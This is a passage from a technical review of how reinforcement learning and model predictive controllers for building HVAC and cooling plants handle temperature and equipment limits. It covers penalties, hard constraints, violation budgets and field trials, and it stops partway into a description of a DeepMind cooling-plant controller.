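# Constraint violations in real-world reinforcement learning and predictive control of buildings and industrial plants

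## How buildings are controlled and where an optimizing controller fits in

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps offices, homes and data centers at usable temperatures. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy bill for HVAC in buildings at around a trillion dollars a year. Most of this equipment follows fixed rules. For about twenty years, engineers have also tried optimizing controllers, programs that search for the settings with the lowest energy use or cost. The two main methods are reinforcement learning (RL) and model predictive control (MPC). An RL program learns from data or trial which actions earn the most reward over time. An MPC program uses a model to plan over a forecast horizon, carries out the first step and then plans again.

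Both methods have to work within limits, such as a permitted range for the room temperature, a cap on how often a compressor may start, and a maximum electrical load. The cheapest permitted way to run a building is usually right at one of these limits. In winter, for example, a room costs less to heat at the bottom of its permitted temperature range than in the middle, so a controller that minimizes energy will tend to keep it near the bottom. A small forecast or sensor error is then enough to cause a constraint violation, meaning that a measured quantity or a command goes outside one of the controller's limits.

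### The path of heat out of a building

In summer, people, computers and sunlight heat the air in a large building's rooms. Fans draw that air back to an air handler, a large metal box that mixes it with outdoor air, filters it and blows it over coils carrying cold or hot water. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical air handler at a college in British Columbia. Three dampers set the mix of outdoor and returning air, and the unit supplies seven zones (six classrooms and an office area), each through its own box that varies the airflow.

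Chilled water in the cooling coil absorbs heat from the air. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, which works like a household refrigerator. Its compressor drives a refrigerant that moves heat from the chilled water to a second loop, the condenser water. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *WaterSense at Work Section 6.4 Chilled Water Systems* (2023), condenser water typically enters the chiller at 80 to 85 °F (27 to 29 °C) and leaves 10 to 20 °F warmer. It then flows to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat into the atmosphere, and returns to the chiller.

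When the cooling tower fans work harder, they use more power, but the condenser water comes back colder and the chiller's compressor needs less. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, an account of a Google and DeepMind system on two real cooling plants, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain that the best balance shifts with the weather, the cooling load and the number of machines running. Simple rules only roughly approximate that balance, which leaves room for an optimizer to improve on them.

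Houses have a shorter chain. A heat pump in heating mode is the same refrigeration machine run in reverse. It takes heat from the outdoor air and delivers it to radiators, floor pipes or indoor air.

### Setpoints, device controllers and the supervisory layer

A setpoint is the target value that a lower-level device controller is meant to hold. For example, a chiller has a setpoint for the temperature of the water it produces, and its controller adjusts the machine until the measured temperature matches. Most device controllers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets the controller's output from the current error (the difference between the setpoint and the measured value), the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change.

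The building management system sits above the device controllers. It is the central computer that collects sensor readings and sends commands to the equipment. It normally runs a sequence of operations, a set of programmed rules that start and stop machines and assign their setpoints. In an example from Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, one rule holds the heating setpoint at 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7:00 to 22:00 and lowers it to 60 °F overnight. Some rules are much more elaborate, such as the standard sequences in Guideline 36 from ASHRAE, the engineering society for the field. According to a summary by ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency council, these include automatic fault detection, supply-air temperatures that change with the number of zones calling for cooling, and separate modes for warm-up, occupied hours and night. In a trial, researchers usually compare the new controller with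 the existing rules or thermostat, which they call the baseline controller.

An optimizing controller usually takes over the choice of setpoints and equipment schedules and leaves the device controllers alone, an arrangement called supervisory control. In one of the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the RL program chose twelve settings every five minutes. They included a water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F), the flow of condenser water (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute), and how many chillers, towers and pumps to run. The building management system then applied its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment.

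Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that RL can also tune the coefficients of an existing PID loop, replace the loop entirely, or be combined with MPC. A program that replaces the loop controls valves and compressors directly, a task that a supervisory program leaves to proven device controls.

### One thermostat problem, written for both methods

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same heating problem in a simulated house in Brussels. A heat pump warms the house's 192 square metres through the floor. On weekdays, the family is at home before 7:00 and after 20:00. The permitted temperature band is centred on 22.5 °C and is narrow during those hours and wide for the rest of the day. Suppose the band is 21.5 to 23.5 °C when the family is home and 17.5 to 27.5 °C when the house is empty, and the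 room is at 19 °C on a winter weekday afternoon. The controller has to decide when to start heating so that the room reaches at least 21.5 °C by 20:00.

An MPC controller answers with a model. The simplest useful one treats the house as a single store of heat:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

Here $T$ is the indoor temperature, $C$ the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, $R$ the resistance of the walls to heat loss, and $Q$ the heat coming in from the heat pump, the sun and the occupants. With round figures of $C$ = 10 kWh per degree, $R$ = 5 degrees per kW, 0 °C outside and 10 kW of heat at full output, the equation gives 4.2 hours to get from 19 to 21.5 °C. Heating therefore has to begin at about 15:45 for the house to be warm by 20:00. A thermostat that raises its setpoint at 20:00 would reach 21.5 °C about four hours late, and one that raises it at 14:00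 every day would waste heat in mild weather.

The controller chooses its start time by planning repeatedly. It measures the room temperature, takes in forecasts of the weather and the comfort band, and searches for the series of compressor levels that uses the least energy while keeping the predicted temperature within the band. The horizon, or how far ahead it plans, is 24 hours in the Brussels example, divided into 96 steps of 15 minutes. The controller carries out only the first step, then measures and plans again so that new information can correct earlier errors. Liebeskind and colleagues used a more detailed model with five temperatures, which matched the simulated house to within about a quarter of a degree on data not used to fit it. They also gave the controller perfect forecasts, which are not available in real buildings.

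RL describes the same afternoon in four terms:

- The **state** is what the program observes at each step. In the Brussels example it consists of 27 numbers, including the distance to each edge of the comfort band, the time of day, the last command, and forecasts up to 12 hours ahead.
- The **action** is the compressor level for the next 15 minutes.
- The **reward** is a score for each step, here the negative of the energy used, usually less a penalty for any time outside the band, since most RL methods have no direct way to accept a constraint.
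- The **policy** is the rule that maps each state to an action.

Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ can give later rewards less weight. At run time, a neural network takes the 27 numbers and returns a compressor level without doing any planning. If training went well, the network turns the heating up at about 15:45 on a cold day, because policies that waited longer earned less reward.

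The drawback of RL is the amount of practice it needs. Each training run in the Brussels study took 1.2 million steps, or about 34 years of operation at 15 minutes a step, which is possible only in simulation. In every RL field paper that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the researchers trained the program in a simulator before connecting it to equipment. This need for a simulator weakens the common argument that RL spares engineers the work of building a model. Luo and colleagues had no simulator of their plants and instead trained on the plants' own records, which provided about 10,000 examples a month.

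The Brussels controllers drive the compressor directly. A supervisory version would instead choose the thermostat's setpoint every 15 minutes and let the heat pump's own controls run the compressor. Nothing else in either description would change.

### Limits on commands and limits on measurements

Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint. An action constraint limits the command itself, for example "the chiller setpoint must be at most 42 °F". Software can guarantee that this constraint is met by checking the command before sending it. An observation constraint limits a later measurement, for example "this water temperature must stay at or below 45 °F over the coming period". The controller can only predict whether the measurement will comply when it sends the command.

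A controller can respect every action constraint and still violate an observation constraint. Suppose that the forecast for the Brussels house is 0 °C, but the evening turns out at −5 °C. The heat pump starts at 15:45 and runs at full output, which is a permitted command at every step. But the walls lose more heat than predicted, so the room has reached only 21.1 °C at 20:00 and enters the band about 48 minutes late. Replanning cannot help once the heating is on, because the heat pump is already at full output. Only an earlier start would have prevented the violation, but starting earlier would use more energy on every evening when the forecast is right.

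Limits can also be grouped by what they protect, separately from when software can check them. Comfort limits, such as the temperature band, protect the people in the room, and nearly all are observation constraints. Equipment and safety limits can apply to either commands or sensor readings. In one of the two plants, Luo and colleagues limited commands by not allowing a chiller to switch on and off more than once in two hours. Limits on pressure, flow or current apply to sensor readings. A room that is half a degree too cold for half an hour is a nuisance, but a chiller without enough water flow can shut down or be damaged. According to Khabbazi and colleagues, MPC trials mostly reflect this difference by penalizing departures from the temperature band and placing hard constraints on the equipment.

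### Measuring a comfort violation

The simplest measure is the violation rate, the share of time outside the band. It counts a tenth of a degree and five degrees alike. The Kelvin-hour (K h) adds the depth. A Kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, and the measure multiplies the size of the violation by its duration. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, compute it at each time step as

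$$v = \max(0,\; T_{\text{low}} - T,\; T - T_{\text{high}}) \times \Delta t$$

and add up the steps. A room 2 K too cold for 3 hours scores 6 K h. The late evening in Brussels starts 0.38 K below the band and recovers almost evenly over 0.8 hours, which comes to about 0.15 K h. The sum has a blind spot of its own, since a room a quarter of a degree too cold for a whole day also scores 6 K h, and few people would notice. A trial that reports only a total therefore leaves open whether anyone was badly uncomfortable.

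Some trials report predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) instead. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the international standard, defines it as the percentage of people likely to feel too warm or too cool. The calculation begins with the predicted mean vote (PMV), the average answer of a large group on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). PMV depends on air temperature, radiant temperature (the warmth of the surrounding surfaces), air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. Then

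$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 - 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2}$$

The PPD is 5% even in a perfectly neutral room, because the formula assumes that some people are never satisfied. In an example from the software library pythermalcomfort, lightly dressed people in air at 25 °C have a PMV of 0.06 and a PPD of 5.1%. Cooling the air to 22 °C, with everything else unchanged, lowers the PMV to −0.47 and raises the PPD to 9.6%.

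PPD reflects what people feel more closely than a temperature band does, but it is a calculated estimate, not a count of complaints. Few buildings measure clothing or activity, so researchers have to assume values for them, and these assumptions can change the result as much as the controller does. Shi and Jones therefore chose Kelvin-hours, which a controller can compute during operation from only temperature readings and the band.

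### How much field evidence exists

Nearly all research on these controllers is done outside real buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed field demonstration of MPC or RL in building HVAC and found 104 papers, about 4% of the 2,892 on the subject. Those 104 papers reported 206 tests.

| | Papers | Tests | Tests of RL | Tests at setpoint level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 24 | 52 | 3 | 39 |
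| Commercial buildings | 80 | 154 | 20 | 109 |
| Total | 104 | 206 | 23 | 148 |

RL accounts for 23 of the 206 tests. The first was in 2006 at a test facility in Iowa, a year after the first MPC test there, and the next RL paper did not appear until 2016. The evidence on how RL behaves in occupied buildings therefore comes from a few dozen experiments at most, and the three in homes each lasted five days or less.

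Many of the other tests were also small. Forty-five of the 206 took place in laboratories. Of the 198 tests with a known duration, 82 lasted less than a week and only 59 lasted a month or more, so most did not cover a full range of weather. In commercial buildings, 110 of the 154 tests covered only some of the rooms or floors. The review's statistics cover test design and savings, though its authors consider many of the savings figures unreliable. The review has no comparable count of constraint violations.

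In 148 of the tests, or 72%, the optimizer adjusted setpoints and the existing device controls stayed in place. When one of these tests stays within its equipment limits, the device controls may be part of the reason. In the other 58 tests, the optimizer moved dampers, valves or compressors itself, so these tests are more direct evidence of what an optimizer does without those controls.

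## How a limit is written: hard constraints, penalties and violation budgets

### Why an energy minimizer needs a margin

An energy-minimizing controller tends to keep a room near the lower temperature limit because a warmer room loses more heat. In the single-store model of the Brussels house, each extra degree indoors adds 0.2 kW of heat loss, or 4.8 kWh a day. Sunshine or preheating can lift the room above the limit for a while, but the controller's objective doesn't reward keeping it there.

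If a controller aims exactly at the lower temperature limit and its errors are as often cold as warm, the room is too cold about half the time it holds this target. In *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024) ran a predictive controller with no safety margin in a simulated house, school and office floor during the two weeks around the year's peak heating load. Temperatures were below the limit in 18 to 21% of time steps, even though the limit dropped by 3 degrees whenever the building was empty. The buildings' default controllers avoid most of these violations by aiming above the occupied limit, by 0.2 degrees in the house and a full degree in the other two.

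How large does the margin have to be? Suppose that prediction errors follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the controller aims at a point $m$ above the lower limit. The room is too cold whenever the error exceeds $m$ in the cold direction. For this to happen 5% of the time,

$$m = 1.645\,\sigma$$

The model that Liebeskind and colleagues fitted to the Brussels house had a typical error of 0.25 K on new data. With that error as $\sigma$, a controller that may violate the limit 5% of the time needs a margin of 0.41 K, so it should aim for 21.9 °C when the minimum is 21.5 °C. Reducing violations to 1% of the time requires a margin of 0.58 K, and reducing them to 0.1% requires 0.77 K. At 0 °C outside, the house needs about 103 kWh of heat a day to stay at 21.5 °C, and the 0.41 K margin adds 2 kWh, or 1.9%. The percentage is higher in milder weather because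 the house needs less heat overall.

The calculation makes the controller look better than it is in two ways. First, errors in buildings cluster in time, because one wrong forecast of a cold front affects a whole evening. Five percent of a 120-day heating season is six days, and the formula allows these to be either scattered quarter-hours or six cold days in a row. Second, errors grow with the length of the forecast, so a temperature planned for eight hours ahead needs a wider margin than one planned for the next quarter-hour.

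Shi and Jones compare five days of predictions with what the building did and, for each step of the planning horizon, base the margin on the error size that 98% of the cases stayed within. This method, a form of conformal prediction, does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution, but it does assume that the coming weeks will resemble those five days.

### Hard limits, penalties and slack

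A margin moves the limit. The other decision is what the optimizer may do when it cannot, or would rather not, stay inside. Write $\ell_k$ for the energy used in time step $k$ and $c_k$ for the number of degrees by which the room is outside its band. The hard-constrained problem is

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell_k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_k = 0 \;\text{ at every step,}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible weather and occupancy. The soft-constrained problem drops the requirement and charges for violations:

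$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell_k + w\,c_k\Big], \qquad w > 0$$

The weight $w$ sets how much energy the controller should use to avoid a given amount of discomfort. With the scaling that Liebeskind and colleagues use, a weight of 1 in their 192-square-metre house makes one K h of discomfort equivalent to 4 kWh of electricity. A controller with a weight of 2 should use up to 8 kWh to avoid one K h and should accept the violation if avoiding it would take more.

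A hard constraint is sometimes impossible to satisfy. On the unexpectedly cold evening in Brussels, the room is at 21.1 °C at 20:00 with the heat pump already at full output. No series of compressor levels satisfies the constraint, so the problem is infeasible and the solver returns no plan. The engineer then needs another rule for what to send to the heat pump while the house is too cold.

Most MPC programs avoid this with slack variables. A slack $s_k$ is an amount by which the program may stretch the band at step $k$:

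$$L_k - s_k \;\le\; T_k \;\le\; U_k + s_k, \qquad s_k \ge 0$$

Here $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the lower and upper limits, and the objective now includes a penalty of $\rho\,s_k$. A plan now always exists, because a large enough slack covers any temperature.

A penalty can still enforce the hard constraint whenever it can be met, by a result from Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) that Liebeskind and colleagues apply. Suppose that letting the temperature violate its limit by $s$ saves energy worth $p\,s$. The net cost of the violation is $(\rho - p)\,s$, which is lowest at $s = 0$ when $\rho$ is larger than $p$. If $\rho$ is above the highest such $p$ in the problem, the penalty is exact, meaning that the program returns the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. When none exists, the plan approaches the smallest possible violation as $\rho$ grows.

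Exactness requires a penalty proportional to the violation. Many programs penalize the square of the violation instead, which makes the problem easier to solve and punishes large violations more. The net change in the objective is then $\rho\,s^2 - p\,s$, which is smallest at $s = p/(2\rho)$. This $s$ is positive for every finite $\rho$, so the controller violates the limit slightly even when it could have avoided doing so. Shi and Jones use squared penalties, as do Shi and colleagues, which is one reason both need another way to decide how much violation to allow.

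Even an exact penalty constrains only the predicted temperature. If the model or the forecast is wrong, the actual room temperature can violate the limit even though the plan satisfies it. Therefore, only limits on commands are "hard" in the full sense.

### The same choice in reinforcement learning

In RL the soft formulation is the ordinary one, with the reward $r_k = -\ell_k - w\,c_k$ at each step. For something closer to a hard limit, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the energy reward separate from the violation:

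$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma_c^{\,k}\, c_k\Big] \le d$$

The policy $\pi$ should earn the highest expected reward $J_r$, counting energy only, while its expected discounted violation $J_c$ stays at or below a bound $d$. Training usually handles the constraint through a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that adjusts itself. The program trains the policy for a while on the reward $-\ell_k - \lambda\,c_k$, estimates the resulting violation $\hat J_c$, and then updates

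$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the clip keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling. If violations exceed the bound, the weight rises and the next round of training puts more effort into comfort. If they fall short of it, the weight drops and the policy can save more energy. The engineer chooses a tolerated amount of violation instead of a weight, which is easier to explain to the people in the building.

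But the bound applies to an average, so it doesn't protect individual hours. Suppose $d$ is equivalent to 1 K h a week. A policy could keep the house within its band for 49 weeks, let it run 2 K too cold for 25 hours in the fiftieth, and still satisfy the constraint, because the average is 1 K h a week. The cold hours are also likely to fall in the coldest week, when heating is most expensive. Discounting weakens the bound further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and 15-minute steps, a violation one day ahead counts for only 38% of an immediate one. The average also covers only the weather used in training, which may not include a winter like the next one. Protecting a particular hour requires a check at that hour, such as the filter on predicted violations that Luo and colleagues used at two real cooling plants.

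### What a tighter limit cost in one simulated house

Published comparisons of MPC and RL usually give each method a different formulation, for example a hard constraint for MPC and a weighted reward for RL. A difference in results may come from either the method or the formulation. Liebeskind and colleagues separated the two by testing both methods with both formulations on the same model of a Brussels house from BOPTEST, a public collection of detailed building simulators.

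The researchers trained two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Both train one network to choose the compressor level and others to predict the long-run reward. SAC explores by keeping its choices partly random, while DDPG adds noise to a single preferred choice. For the soft formulation, the researchers ran MPC, SAC and DDPG at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. For the hard formulation, they used an MPC with an exact penalty ($\rho = 1000$) and versions of SAC and DDPG with a Lagrange multiplier, a bound of $d = 0$ and a ceiling of 100. They also trained SAC and DDPG at a fixed weight of 100. The baseline was a simple feedback controller that aimed for 0.2 K above the lower limit and used no forecasts.

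The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods outside summer. The RL figures are also averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation shown for the violations.

| Controller | How the limit was written | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Setpoint 0.2 K above lower limit | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Penalty, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Penalty, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 ± 5.9 |
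| DDPG | Penalty, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 ± 6.6 |
| SAC | Penalty, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 ± 0.3 |
| DDPG | Penalty, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 ± 0.4 |
| MPC | Hard, exact penalty | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Hard, Lagrange multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| DDPG | Hard, Lagrange multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 ± 6.0 |

Every controller with hard constraints violated the temperature band. This was unavoidable in the test, because a period could begin with the room already outside its limits and the house has no cooling. The violations averaged about a hundredth of a degree (4.3 K h over 336 hours).

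With a bound of zero, the update could only raise the Lagrange multiplier, because the violation is never negative, and in all ten runs the multiplier ended at its ceiling of 100. The RL controllers described as hard-constrained therefore had soft constraints with a large weight, which the researchers had set by choosing the ceiling. For DDPG, the constraint had no clear benefit. The Lagrangian version used 30% more electricity than the version with a weight of 2, and its violations were only 1.6 K h lower, far less than the spread between training runs.

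At a weight of 2, the electricity use of the three algorithms differed by at most 2%. Switching from that weight to the hard formulation raised electricity use by 7% in MPC and by 30 to 33% in RL. These results support Liebeskind and colleagues' conclusion that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does. The algorithm did affect violations, since the two RL controllers had about twice the violations of MPC at the same weight. MPC's advantage came partly from exact 24-hour forecasts of the heat given off by the family and its appliances, which the RL controllers did not receive. In the mildest test period, SAC mostly had the better trade-off between energy use and violations.

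Most of the optimizing controllers had far fewer comfort violations than the baseline because they could start heating before the comfort band narrowed. About half of the baseline's 59.1 K h of violations occurred in the two hours after a change in the band. In this house, the hard MPC used 8% less electricity than the baseline and had less than a tenth of its violations, though a baseline with a preheating timer would have been harder to beat.

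The twelve weights trace a curve of electricity use against violations, and its slope is the extra electricity needed to avoid one more K h of violation. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, this was at most 0.003 kWh per square metre, or 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Between a weight of 2 and the hard formulation, MPC needed 0.069 kWh per square metre, or 13 kWh for the house, nearly half of what it used for heating on an average day. Over the same range, SAC needed 25 kWh per K h and DDPG 75 kWh. At 30 cents per kWh, avoiding one K h costs less than 20 cents in the lower range and about 4 dollars with MPC in the upper one.

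The curve also rises abruptly at the lowest weights, where the best-scoring policy is to leave the heat pump off and accept the penalty. This produced 2,390 K h of violations, an average of 7 degrees outside the band around the clock. MPC began to heat at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, while the RL programs began at lower weights. An engineer who copies a weight in this range from one algorithm to another could end up with a cold house.

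These figures come from one simulated house in one climate, with exact forecasts and an MPC model fitted to the same simulator that tested it. The exact forecasts matter most because forecast errors are the main cause of violations, and safety margins exist to absorb them. The study therefore measures the cost of a limit when those errors are absent.

### How researchers usually choose the weight

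Togashi (2025) reviewed 79 RL studies in *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control*. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, Togashi found 68 different reward structures, with weights chosen by trial. Most studies report results for only one weight, so readers cannot tell whether a small change in the weight would have altered the building's behavior a lot or a little.

In *ADAPT* (2026), a study of HVAC controllers that transfer between buildings, the reward combines a PPD-based comfort penalty with an energy coefficient of 20 and a smoothness coefficient of 5 or 3. The paper justifies these values only as "empirically established". *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) mostly kept its simulation software's default weight of 0.5 as the fairest balance between comfort and power.

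The even split is less neutral than it sounds. In rewards of this kind, as in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), the reward has the form

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E\,P \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\,c$$

where $P$ is the electrical power, $c$ the number of degrees outside the band (20 to 26 °C in that study, summed over eight zones), and $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ are scaling constants that bring watts and degrees to a similar size. At $\omega = 0.5$ the weights cancel, and the exchange rate is simply $\lambda_T/\lambda_E$. With constants of, say, 1 per degree and 0.0001 per watt, one degree of violation is worth 10 kW of power. In a small house that is close to a hard limit, and in a large office it is close to no limit at all.

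A weight that balances comfort against energy use in one building does not carry over to the next. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, cites Togashi on how often researchers tune weights by hand for each environment. It divides the comfort and energy terms by normalizing constants so that one weight can express a similar trade-off across buildings. This makes the weight portable, but nobody living in the house can tell from a weight of 0.4 how cold the bedroom will get.

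### Budgets: stating the permitted violation in advance

With a violation budget, the user states how much violation is acceptable, and the controller adjusts how conservatively it operates until the measured violation matches that amount. Researchers have tried budgets for the share of time outside the band and for Kelvin-hours of violation.

**A budget for time.** The controller by Shi and colleagues works with a permitted share $\alpha$, for example 5% of all time steps, a level that a European standard for indoor environments suggests. It keeps a running account $a_t$:

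$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \eta\,(\alpha - v_t)$$

The value of $v_t$ is 1 if the room is outside its band and 0 otherwise. Each compliant step adds a little to the account, and each violation subtracts much more. The account sets the safety margin, which is zero when the account is full and grows toward the largest error in the calibration data as the account empties. If the account runs out, or if the temperature leaves a much wider range such as 15 to 30 °C, the existing thermostat takes over until the account recovers. This automatic return of control to the baseline controller is called a hand-back.

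The account makes a guarantee possible without any knowledge of how forecast errors behave. Adding up the updates and rearranging gives the share of time in violation after $t$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i = \alpha + \frac{a_0 - a_t}{\eta\,t}$$

As long as the account never falls below some fixed level, the last term shrinks toward zero, and the long-run share of violations cannot exceed $\alpha$. Handing control back to the old thermostat provides that floor, assuming the thermostat, left alone for long enough, keeps violations below the budget. The guarantee holds only in the long run. With $\eta = 0.1$ and steps of 15 minutes, if the account has dropped by 1, the share can still be 1.5 percentage points over budget after a week. In one field run that began with a full account, the share stayed above its 5% budget for much of the week before coming down to it.

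In the three simulated buildings, the controller with a 5% violation budget was in violation 4.2 to 4.8% of the time. It spent 73 to 80% less time in violation than the same controller without a margin and used 2.8 to 3.7% more energy. Avoiding the first violations takes little extra energy, as in the Liebeskind curve.

The researchers then ran the controller in the summer of 2024 in the Polydome, a 600-square-metre lecture hall with 200 seats at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. The limits were 21 and 25 °C. They compared periods of four to six days with nearly identical average outdoor temperatures. Under its usual thermostat, the hall stayed within the limits throughout. With a 5% budget, it was outside them 5.00% of the time and used 20.5% less energy than under the thermostat. With a 10% budget, it was outside them 8.33% of the time and used 24.3% less energy.

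The violation budget worked as intended, and the trial shows that a building can use the margin below its temperature limit in a controlled way. It does not show how much of the saving came from prediction. The usual thermostat cooled the hall to 23 °C, two degrees below the upper limit, while the new controller let it warm to nearly 25 °C. Turning the old thermostat up by a degree or more would have produced some of the saving, but the trial did not include such a run.

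A time budget, like the violation rate, does not account for how deep violations are. In the simulations, the same 5% budget led to violations of 0.03 K h in the house and 0.88 K h in the school, about thirty times as much. Only the penalty that remains in the objective favors shallow violations over deep ones.

**A budget for Kelvin-hours.** Shi and Jones therefore changed the account so that it measures severity. The user sets a budget $\alpha$ in K h per step, and the update becomes

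$$\eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + K_P\,(\alpha - v_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is now the account, $v_t$ is the violation in K h during the last step, and the gain $K_P$ is 0.25. The controller starts with a full safety margin inside the user's limits. Unspent budget widens the band, first back to the stated limits and then beyond them, up to a cap of 1 K in the simulations. Overspending narrows the band again until the full margin is back.

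A budget of 0.02 K h per 15-minute step permits 1.9 K h of violation a day, the same as being 0.08 K outside the band all day. Each step without a violation widens the band by 0.02 K, so a margin of half a degree disappears after about six hours without violations. A step spent 0.4 K too cold uses 0.1 K h and narrows the band by 0.08 K, which cancels the widening from four steps without a violation.

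In the simulated Brussels house, the final average violation stayed close to the budget with four kinds of prediction model, at 0.0197 or 0.0198 for a budget of 0.02. The weakest result came with the noisiest sensors and the worst forecasts, where the average was 0.043 for a budget of 0.05 and varied widely between runs. In an apartment with two rooms on a shared heat pump, separate budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 gave averages of 0.0194 and 0.0491, so one person's room can have a stricter budget than another's.

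Shi and Jones also ran an ordinary soft-constrained MPC at six penalty weights. The violations changed unevenly with the weight and varied more between runs. With one weight, the violation ended near 0.02, but only after a large violation early on, and nobody could have known beforehand which weight would achieve this. The budget controller used slightly more energy for the same final violation because it reacted along the way.

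In the simulation with imperfect forecasts, tightening the violation budget from 0.05 to 0.02 avoided about 40 K h of violations over two weeks and raised the whole house's energy use by about 15 kWh, or 0.4 kWh per K h avoided. This is within the range that Liebeskind and colleagues found at the loose end of their curve for the same house.

The field test took place in an occupied single-family house in Switzerland between February and May 2026. An off-site computer sent water-temperature setpoints to the commercial heat pump, whose own controls still ran the machine. The residents' feedback shaped the lower limit on indoor temperature, which was 21.5 °C in dull weather and dropped to 19.5 °C in strong sunshine. Only temperatures below this limit counted as violations. The figures below are the published averages converted to daily totals.

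| Controller | Days | Budget (K h/day) | Measured (K h/day) | Heat delivered (kWh/day) | Mean outdoor temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump's default | 6 | none | 0.2 | 97 | 8.1 |
| K h budget 0.015 | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 84 | 6.3 |
| K h budget 0.030 | 6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 63 | 9.7 |
| K h budget 0.050 | 6 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 27 | 12.6 |
| MPC, penalty weight 50 | 2 | none | 0.5 | 105 | 4.8 |
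| MPC, penalty weight 5 | 2 | none | 1.5 | 88 | 4.8 |
| MPC, penalty weight 1 | 2 | none | 5.2 | 67 | 6.6 |

The violations almost exactly matched the two smaller budgets, even though someone opened a window on about the fourth day of one run. The largest budget was not really tested because the weather was so mild that the house did not get cold enough to use it up, even with the heating nearly off for the last three days. The evidence that a real house can follow a Kelvin-hour budget therefore comes from twelve days of operation.

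Shi and Jones rule out comparing energy use between the periods, and the run with the lowest heat use also had the warmest weather. The effect on comfort is clearer, as the residents' rooms were about half a degree cooler under the violation budgets than under the default control, and the measured violations were 7 to 14 times as large. The budgets allowed these violations, so the controller worked as intended.

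A running average also lets the controller save unused violation budget for later. The update formula sets no ceiling on the saved amount, so three mild days without violations at a budget of 0.030 leave 8.6 K h unused. When a cold spell follows, the controller can plan to hold the house at the cap, which was half a degree below the stated limit in the Swiss test, for most of a day before the band begins to tighten. The cap keeps this planned violation shallow, but it does not limit unplanned violations, such as those caused by a failed forecast or a heat pump that is too small for the night. The controller can only compensate for those by reducing its later violations.

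## Predicting and filtering out violations: two cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

A violation budget corrects a controller after a violation. A controller can also predict the consequences of each command before sending it and discard commands that seem likely to cause a violation. Luo and colleagues describe how DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, tried this on two working cooling plants. One cools several university buildings, and the other cools a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

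The team called its RL program BCOOLER, short for "BVE-based COnstrained Optimization Learner with Ensemble Regularization". BVE, or behavior value estimation, means learning from records of what earlier controllers did and what followed. The team considered both formulations from the previous section, but it found specific penalty values very hard to obtain and could not guarantee that a hard constraint on a future measurement would be met. It therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, that BCOOLER respects the limits on measurements if its predictions are correct.

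### One five-minute decision

Every five minutes, BCOOLER has about one minute to read the sensors and return twelve settings for the plant. Fixed rules first determine how many chillers should run. The learned part of the program then chooses the remaining settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows.

BCOOLER first lists candidate combinations of settings. Even a coarse grid with four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations, so it builds them one setting at a time and drops any value that breaks an action constraint before moving to the next. This leaves about 100,000 permitted combinations, and if there are more, it keeps a random sample of about that size. Most candidates are close to the previous command, to allow fine adjustments, and a few are further away.

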